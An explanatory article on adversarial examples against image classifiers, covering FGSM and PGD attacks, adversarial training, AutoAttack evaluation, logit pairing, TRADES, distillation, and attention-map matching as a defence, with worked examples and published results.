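# Matching attention maps of clean and perturbed inputs as a defence against adversarial examples

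## What are adversarial perturbations, and how are networks trained to resist them?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. People often cannot see the change, but it usually makes the network's hidden layers respond to different regions of the image. One family of defences trains the network to keep its attention maps (grids that show how strongly a layer responds at each position) the same for clean and perturbed images. The losses used to compare these maps come from attention transfer, a technique for training small networks to imitate large ones. These defences build on adversarial training and compete with simpler methods that constrain only the network's final outputs.

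### How an attack works

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes them through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer outputs an activation tensor, meaning one grid of numbers for each of its channels, and the last layer reduces everything to one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

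$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1, and it grows as $p_y$ shrinks.

An attack turns this procedure around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss; an attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it:

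$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The condition under the "max" sets the perturbation budget, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range. If the largest logit for $x + \delta$ belongs to a class other than $y$, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example.

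*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change can matter, using a linear classifier as the example. The classifier computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. To lower the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon m n$.

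Suppose each of the 3,072 weights is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the classifier gives a picture a score of +3. Moving one input by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score changes it by less than 0.002, but moving all 3,072 this way lowers it by about 4.8, to −1.8, which reverses the label. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.09, because its contributions mostly cancel. With the same limit per pixel, the change in score an attack can cause grows with the number of pixels.

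Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%, with a much larger budget of 0.25, which people can still read through because the digits are nearly pure black and white. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from mostly linear pieces because those are easier to train, and the authors argued that the weakness comes along with the pieces. Their attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats the loss as if it were linear around the image and takes one step of the largest permitted size:

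$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input number, the direction in which the loss rises, and ordinary backpropagation computes it.

If the loss really were linear within the budget, one step would be the best possible attack. Usually it is not, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

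$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a step moves a pixel outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ clips it back to the edge. The attack normally starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-20 runs the attack for 20 steps.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and on handwritten digits the error rate under FGSM dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. The form now in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a min-max problem:

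$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. In practice, the formula becomes two nested loops. For each batch of images, the inner loop runs PGD against the current network to find a perturbation with high loss for each image. The outer loop then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their correct labels. The next batch needs new adversarial examples because the network's parameters have changed.

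If the outer loop could drive the worst-case loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the network on that data. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum that defines this loss. Mądry and colleagues gave some evidence that the approximation is good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that a network able to resist PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

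Adversarial training works poorly when the attack in its inner loop is weak. Networks trained with FGSM instead of PGD at large perturbation budgets overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained with PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input.

The method is also slow, because each attack step needs its own backpropagation pass. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) estimate in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that training with $k$ steps takes roughly $k$ times as long. Their training run on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, took about six days on 53 graphics processors.

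### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained version scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without details of the attack, and it is only an upper bound because a better attack could lower it.

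Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows, which researchers call the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but can use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples against a substitute network in the hope that they also fool the target. Transfer attacks are weaker than white-box attacks. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on clean images. A defence tested only against transfer attacks has therefore passed only the easier test. The perturbation budget is also a simplification. Kannan and colleagues chose it because it suits benchmarks, and they expected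 real attackers to do other things.

White-box tests can mislead because of gradient masking, where a defence makes its gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an easy way for this to happen. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD can't use it to find an attack.

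Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that needs no hand-picked step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure to push the image towards a chosen wrong class, trying nine in turn. Its loss divides one difference between logits by another, so rescaling the logits has no effect.
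- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the network's output scores but no gradients, so it is a black-box attack of a stronger kind than transfer, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail. The variety matters because attacks can differ greatly in how well they work against the same defence. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB did not lower it at all, while Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44% and the full ensemble to 18.50%. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. PGD adversarial training held up comparatively well, with the robust accuracy of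 Mądry and colleagues' network falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

Papers now usually report AutoAttack results alongside those for older attacks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have accuracies of 82–94% on clean images and 27–64% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy is still substantially lower than that of undefended models with the same architecture.

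### Constraining the outputs

Adversarial training teaches a network that a clean cat and its perturbed version are both cats. Nothing in the loss tells it that they are the same cat. Kannan and colleagues thought this information worth adding, and proposed logit pairing. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with adversarial versions $\tilde{x}_i$, and with $f$ for the function from image to logits, the training loss is

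$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the usual loss of adversarial training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This asks for a good deal more than the right label, since the score of every class has to agree. It is even stricter than asking for equal probabilities, because adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged but still costs something here. On ImageNet it raised white-box accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%, a gain that did not survive stronger attacks, as the title of *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) suggests.

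Matching losses can raise measured robustness for reasons unrelated to the idea behind them, as a control experiment by Kannan and colleagues showed. They trained a network to give similar logits to randomly paired clean images. Most pairs came from different classes, so matching them made no sense as a way to teach the network that two pictures are the same, yet measured robustness on handwritten digits rose. Simply penalising large logits did slightly better, with 86.4% white-box accuracy compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

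TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a decomposition. A network fails on an attacked image either because it was wrong about the clean one, or because it was right but the image lies so close to a decision boundary that the budget reaches across. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

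Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term with a generic loss whose two arguments can be swapped. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. The first term therefore penalises wrong answers on clean images, and the second penalises changes in the probabilities anywhere within the perturbation budget. Because the second term does not use the label, the inner loop looks for the perturbation that moves the probabilities furthest, whereas logit pairing uses the one that most raises the loss on the correct label.

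A network that gives the same output for every image satisfies the second term perfectly, and only the first term rules it out. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and a weight of 6, they reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.43% robust accuracy under a 1,000-step attack. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy to 53.08%.

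The target can also come from a different network. In distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced to compress large models, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. Both networks first divide their logits by a temperature $\tau$, which makes the probabilities less extreme and brings out how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. With $S_\tau(x)$ and $T_\tau(x)$ for the student's and the teacher's softened probabilities, the student minimises

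$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_\tau(x),\, T_\tau(x)\big)$$

in the notation of Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. At high temperatures, and with the logits centred on zero, this amounts to matching the logits themselves, as Hinton and colleagues showed.

Whether robustness passes from teacher to student is a separate matter. In Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, students of an ordinary teacher had 0% robust accuracy under PGD-20. A teacher with 44.46% passed on 38.21% to a small student that saw only clean images, which is impressive, but a different robust teacher with 45.75% passed on just 5.46%. The authors then gave the student the perturbed image and kept the teacher on the clean one:

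$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_\tau(x+\delta),\, T_\tau(x)\big)$$

With the first teacher, the small student now reached 50.22%, above the teacher itself.

The teacher does not have to be robust for this arrangement to work. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) penalised the squared difference between a student's logits on perturbed images and those of a network learning only from clean images. The student reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 57.55% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 86.82% and 52.87% for plain adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues' students with 0% robust accuracy also had an ordinary teacher, but they were trained without perturbed images, which probably explains the different result.

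All these losses depend only on the network's logits. Two images can produce the same logits through quite different activity in earlier layers, and none of the losses penalises that difference. Kannan and colleagues proposed, at the end of their paper, pairing the intermediate features of the clean and perturbed images instead of the logits.

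## What is an attention map, and what is attention transfer?

Kannan and colleagues suggested pairing intermediate features but left open which ones to compare. A convolutional layer can output tens of thousands of numbers for one small photograph, and many may have little bearing on the answer. To make small networks more accurate, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, reduced each layer's output to a single grid, the attention map, and trained a small network to reproduce the maps of a larger one. They called this attention transfer, a form of distillation in which the student learns to match where the teacher's layers respond, either instead of or in addition to matching the teacher's output probabilities.

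Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a different kind of attention called self-attention, a set of weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of every other part. The maps in this section involve no such weights and only summarise a convolutional layer's output. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "attention transfer" to mean copying self-attention from one transformer to another, so the names are easy to mix up.

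### From activations to a map

Suppose a layer outputs an activation tensor $A$ with $C$ channels on a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and write $A_k(u,v)$ for the number in channel $k$ at row $u$ and column $v$. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and its numbers are large where that pattern appears in the image. An attention map merges the $C$ grids into one. Zagoruyko and Komodakis defined three ways to do it:

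$$F_{\text{sum}}(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{C}|A_k(u,v)|$$

$$F_{\text{sum}}^{\,p}(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{C}|A_k(u,v)|^p$$

$$F_{\max}^{\,p}(u,v)=\max_{k}\,|A_k(u,v)|^p$$

Here $p$ is an exponent, not a probability. The plain sum favours positions where many channels respond. Raising the activations to a power before adding them gives more weight to the strongest ones, and the effect grows with $p$. The maximum ignores everything except the single strongest channel. The difference shows up if one position has four channels with an activation of 2 each, and another has only one active channel, with an activation of 3:

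| Map | Four channels at 2 | One channel at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 9 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 64 | 81 |
| Maximum | 2 | 3 |

Zagoruyko and Komodakis used the sum of squares in most of their experiments. It still gives the busier position a higher value, but the ratio between the two positions is smaller than with the plain sum.

All three definitions assume that the size of an activation indicates how much it matters for a given image, which may be false because a layer can respond strongly to something that later layers ignore. Zagoruyko and Komodakis supported this assumption mostly by looking at maps. In a face recognition network, the middle layers responded most around the eyes, nose and lips, while the top layers responded to the whole face. They also found that more accurate networks had maps that matched the objects in the picture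 more closely and had peaks that weaker networks' maps lacked. A small network might therefore do better by learning to respond in the same places, but if good maps are only a by-product of accuracy, copying them would achieve little.

### The transfer loss

To compare a student's map with a teacher's, Zagoruyko and Komodakis flatten each map into a vector, divide the vector by its length and measure the distance between the two results. With $s_j$ and $t_j$ for the student's and the teacher's flattened maps at the $j$-th pair of layers, the student minimises

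$$L(\theta_S,x,y)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j}\left\|\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|_2}-\frac{t_j}{\|t_j\|_2}\right\|_2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, $\beta$ weights the term that compares the maps, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean norm. The teacher's parameters stay fixed while the student trains. A map has no channel dimension, so the two networks can have different numbers of channels, and the loss needs no extra parameters to match their shapes. If the maps differ in size, interpolation can bring them to the same resolution.

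The same calculation works for any two maps of equal size, including those of a clean image and its perturbed version. Take a layer with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. For the clean image, the channels are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{and}\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{so the squared-sum map is}\ \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the perturbed image they are

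$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{and}\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{which gives}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The perturbation has moved the strongest response from the top left to the bottom right. Flattened, the maps are (9, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 9). Both have length $\sqrt{82}\approx 9.06$, and dividing by it gives about (0.99, 0, 0, 0.11) and (0.11, 0, 0, 0.99). The distance between the normalized maps is about 1.25. Since maps contain no negative numbers, the largest possible distance is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which occurs when two maps are never active in the same place. The distance depends on the type of map, and would be 0.89 here with plain sums and 1.40 with fourth powers.

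Zagoruyko and Komodakis wrote that normalisation, the division by length, is important for successful training. They gave no reason and published no comparison without it, but the example suggests why it might be. Without normalisation, the distance between the two maps would be 11.3. If a different perturbation doubled every activation, the clean map (9, 0, 0, 1) would become (36, 0, 0, 4). The raw distance would be 27.2, more than twice as large, although the layer would respond in the same places. The normalised distance would be zero. Between a teacher and a student, the problem would be constant, because a network with more channels adds up more terms and tends to have larger numbers in its maps. Training could then go towards matching the teacher's scale. With normalisation, however, the loss can't detect a change in the overall strength of a layer's response.

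Where the loss is applied depends on the architecture. Residual networks consist of blocks that each add their output to their input. The blocks form groups, and the grid gets smaller from one group to the next. If teacher and student have the same depth, the loss can compare their maps after every block. If the teacher is deeper, the loss compares the maps at the end of each group, where the two networks' grids still have the same size. Residual networks for CIFAR-10 usually have three groups, with grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, so the last map is quite coarse. Zagoruyko and Komodakis thought such small images limited how much the method could help, and expected attention to matter more at higher resolution.

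Their published code computes a slightly different loss. *torchdistill* (2020), which describes a software library for distillation, points out that the code uses the mean squared error between normalised maps. This averages the squared differences, whereas the printed formula takes the square root of their sum. In the example above, the code would give 0.39 instead of 1.25. The student did not train well with the printed formula and the original settings, which include $\beta=1000$, so the library follows the code. The original paper mentions dividing 1,000 by the number of elements in the map and by the batch size, which brings $\beta$ to around 0.1. That accounts for the averaging but not for the squaring.

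In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) at first summed the squared differences over a 32 × 32 map instead of averaging them, which made the map term 1,024 times too large. The program still ran without errors, so this kind of mistake is easy to miss. A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the exact form of the loss.

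### Maps based on gradients

Activations show where a layer responds, but not whether the response affects the answer. Gradients come closer to measuring that. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also defined a gradient-based map, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$J=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

This is the same gradient whose sign FGSM uses to build an attack. It is largest at pixels where a small change would affect the loss most. Attention transfer adds $\frac{\beta}{2}\|J_S-J_T\|_2$ to the student's training loss, where $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the student's and teacher's gradients. Because the loss now contains a gradient, training requires differentiating twice, and the second backward pass takes about as much computation as the first.

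They also tried a version without a teacher. It computes the gradient map of an image and of its mirror image, flips the second map back and penalises the difference. Map matching likewise compares a clean image and its perturbed version within a single network.

None of the activation-based maps refers to a particular class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already introduced a map that does, the class activation map (CAM). It requires a network with a simple ending, in which global average pooling reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to one number and a single linear layer turns these numbers into logits. Leaving out constants, the logit for class $c$ is

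$$z_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)=\sum_{u,v}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c\,A_k(u,v)}_{M_c(u,v)}$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. The second form only changes the order of addition, but it splits the logit into one contribution per position. These contributions are the map $M_c$. Positive values support the class and negative values count against it. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of standard networks to get this structure, and in most cases that reduced classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

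Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction on architecture by taking the channel weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad G_c(u,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the logit for class $c$ rises, on average over positions, when channel $k$ becomes more active. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map $G_c$ keeps only the regions that support the class. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired object and located it less accurately. In a network with CAM's simple ending, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor, so the two methods' maps differ only by that factor and the ReLU.

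There is some evidence that these weights track what the network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Both correlations are positive but low, so even a class-specific map is only a rough guide to the regions that affect the score.

The 2 × 2 example shows how the two families differ. Suppose its two channels feed directly into the logits, and that the first has a weight of +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", while the second has the opposite weights. The clean image then has the cat map

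$$M_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

whose entries add up to a cat logit of 2. The dog map is the same with the signs reversed, and the dog logit is −2. For the perturbed image, the cat logit is 1 − 3 = −2 and the dog logit is 2, so the network changes its answer. In this case the attention map moves as well, and a loss on the maps would penalise the change.

But suppose another perturbation swaps the contents of the two channels. The first channel now has a 1 at the bottom right, and the second has a 3 at the top left. The squared-sum map is still (9, 0, 0, 1), so its distance from the clean map is zero. But the cat logit is now 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies the image as a dog. Summing over the channels has removed the information that separates the two classes. *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2019) lists the channel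 dimension as what attention transfer loses. The cat map would change, because its top-left entry goes from 3 to −3. A class-specific map is therefore sensitive to some changes that an attention map misses, but it requires choosing a class, and Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists several later distillation methods that transfer CAM or Grad-CAM maps.

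### Results on clean images

Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured only clean accuracy, so their results are evidence about the value of attention maps in training, not about robustness to adversarial attacks.

Their main CIFAR-10 experiments compared attention transfer with output distillation, which matches softened probabilities, and with matching full activations, which used an extra convolutional layer to convert the student's channels to the teacher's. The table gives the median test error over five runs, in per cent. WRN-16-2 is a wide residual network with 16 layers and twice the basic number of channels, and NIN (Network-in-Network) is an older convolutional design.

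| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error | Student alone | Full activations | Attention transfer | Output distillation | Attention transfer and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN-thin | NIN-wide | 7.28 | 9.38 | 9.05 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| WRN-16-1 | WRN-16-2 | 6.31 | 8.77 | 8.51 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 |
| WRN-16-1 | WRN-40-1 | 6.58 | 8.77 | 8.62 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 |
| WRN-16-2 | WRN-40-2 | 5.23 | 6.31 | 6.24 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 |

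Attention transfer beat transferring full activations in every comparison, even though an attention map contains far less information. With the WRN-16-2 teacher, attention transfer lowered the WRN-16-1 student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%, while transferring full activations lowered it only to 8.51%. Perhaps a small network cannot reproduce everything a larger one computes and does better with a simpler target. Output distillation did better than attention transfer for this pair, with an error of 7.41% alone and 7.51% when the two were combined. In the other three pairs, combining the two methods gave the lowest error, 0.14 to 0.24 percentage points below the better single method.

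The exact definition of the map made little difference. With the WRN-16-2 teacher, the student's error was 7.99% for plain sums, 7.93% for squares, 8.09% for fourth powers and 8.08% for the maximum.

The gradient-based maps also helped, though the evidence is weaker because each figure comes from a single run. A thin NIN without batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales activations during training) had an error of 13.5%. Transferring gradient maps from a teacher and output distillation each reduced it to 12.1%. Penalising large gradients without a teacher gave 12.5%, so most of the improvement may have come from smaller gradients rather than the teacher's pattern. The mirror-image penalty, also without a teacher, gave 11.8%. Activation-based transfer had the lowest error, 11.2%, but it used a different teacher, so the comparison is not exact.

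On ImageNet, attention transfer from a 34-layer residual network lowered an 18-layer student's error from 30.4% to 29.3%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis could not get output distillation to work on ImageNet and suggested that theirs was the first transfer method to succeed there. In *torchdistill*'s reproduction with the same pair of architectures, attention transfer again improved accuracy, by 1.15 percentage points, but output distillation improved it more, by 1.48.

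Later comparisons on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, mostly favour output distillation too. In *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025), a WRN-16-2 student reached 73.26% accuracy when trained alone, 74.08% with attention transfer from a WRN-40-2 teacher and 74.92% with output distillation. Attention transfer can also lower accuracy when the student and teacher have different architectures. MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices, scored 64.60% alone and 59.40% with attention transfer from VGG13, an older network without residual blocks. Output distillation from the same teacher raised accuracy to 67.37%.

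Balachandran and Prashant's comparison is more relevant to defences that already match outputs, because they added attention transfer to output distillation and kept everything else the same. Across 15 paired runs with residual students on CIFAR-100, adding attention transfer lowered accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on average. MobileNetV2 gained 0.62 points, but over only three runs. The weight of the map loss, $\beta$, mattered a great deal. For their smallest student, $\beta=10$ barely changed accuracy on average, but $\beta=10{,}000$ lowered it by 6.78 points in a single run.

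Attention transfer did bring the student's maps closer to the teacher's, so a failure to match them does not explain the weak results. Balachandran and Prashant compared the deepest matched maps on 2,025 images that all their models classified correctly, and the student with attention transfer was closer to the teacher on every image. On the examples they selected for display, its map error was about 32 times smaller than with output distillation alone. Over repeated runs, however, students of that design were 0.24 points less accurate with attention transfer than without it.

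## Do attacks succeed because they move the attention map?

Balachandran and Prashant's student networks closely matched their teacher's attention maps, but this did not improve their performance on clean images. Matching the maps of a clean image and its perturbed version could still help if attacks cause errors by moving the map. But the map may move only because the attack changes all the network's other activations, in which case keeping the map still might not correct the error.

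### Maps before and after an attack

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, measured how far attacks move attention maps and based a map-matching defence on the result. They started with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the 38,245 that InceptionV3, a standard convolutional network, classified correctly. Their attack, which takes one gradient step towards the class the network gave the lowest probability, changed the predicted label of 74.1% of the images.

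They computed a Grad-CAM map, which is an 8 × 8 grid for this network, for each clean and attacked image. They selected the same number of strongest cells in both maps, then divided the number of cells in both selections by the number in at least one. The score ranges from 0 for disjoint selections to 1 for identical ones. The last column of the table gives the average overlap between two random selections, which is not one of their measurements.

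| Cells selected | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

Attention maps move more when the attack succeeds, whatever the number of cells, but the difference is modest. Even a successful attack leaves much of the map unchanged. With five cells, the overlap is 0.393 when the attack succeeds, which means the clean and perturbed maps share a little under three cells. When the attack fails, the overlap is 0.574, which means a little over three and a half shared cells.

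They repeated the analysis with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. For the eight most important image regions, the overlap was 0.138 for successful attacks and 0.212 for failed ones. Overlap was again lower for successful attacks, so the result doesn't depend on Grad-CAM alone. LIME relies on random sampling, which may account for some of the low overlap in both groups.

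All of this evidence is correlational, because Wu and colleagues sorted images by whether the attack had worked and compared two groups that already differed before the attack. On the clean images, the overlap between the attention map's strongest region and the box around the object was 0.701 for images that kept their label under attack and 0.647 for those that lost it. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images where this overlap was below 0.5. Some property of these images could make both the label and the map easier to disturb.

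A Grad-CAM map is also computed for a particular class, which the definition of the overlap measurement doesn't specify. If each map was for the class the network predicted, a successful attack changed which class the map explained, and that alone would reduce the overlap. If both maps were for the correct class, the attack still changed the logit whose gradients supply the map's channel weights, so the measurement isn't independent of the label in either case.

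An earlier version of the paper, Wu, Sang and colleagues' *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation* (2018), tracks the maps over repeated rounds of the attack. After one round, successful attacks had an average overlap of 0.451. After two rounds, the attack had succeeded on 96.8% of the images and the overlap was 0.277. A third round raised the success rate only to 98.1%, but the overlap fell again, to 0.209. So the maps kept moving after nearly all the labels had changed, as one would expect if their movement mainly reflects how strongly the attack disturbed the network.

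### Attacks aimed at the map

Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding a term to the attack's objective that rewards a large distance between the attacked image's Grad-CAM map and the region that was strongest in the clean image. With a budget of 4/255 and three steps, the added term lowered accuracy from 13.6% to 10.8%. The 2018 version of the paper reports these figures for FGSM and the 2022 version reports them for PGD, which fits the three steps better. For an iterated form of the attack that targets the least likely class, accuracy fell from 3.8% to 3.3%.

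On 38,245 images, these differences amount to about 1,070 and 190 additional errors. The experiment intervenes only on the attacker's objective. The new term changes the image, which changes all the activations, and these change both the map and the logits. Pushing the map made two short attacks somewhat stronger, but without a comparison against some other extra term, or against more steps, it's hard to say whether the change in the map was responsible.

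Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, went further and dropped the classification loss in some of their attacks. They computed a class-specific map by tracing the score of the correct class back through the layers to the pixels. One loss, called suppress, reduces the total size of this map. Another, called distract, divides the map by its largest value and moves it as far as possible from the clean image's map, so weakening the whole map does not directly improve this loss.

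Both losses changed ResNet50's prediction on nearly every image. Ordinary PGD did too, so an attack can succeed without targeting the attention map. The losses differed more in how well their adversarial examples transferred to other networks. The table gives the percentage error rates of four of the seven networks Chen and colleagues tried. The combined loss compares the map of the correct class with that of the runner-up and adds the classification loss.

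| Network | PGD | Suppress | Distract | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| VGG19 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| ResNet152 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 63.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 53.3 |

The suppress and distract losses beat PGD on every network except DenseNet121, though several of the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to different networks relying on similar regions, so that a perturbation that disturbs one network's map tends to disturb the others'. But another loss, which subtracted the runner-up class's map from the correct class's map without normalisation, transferred worse than PGD to all seven networks.

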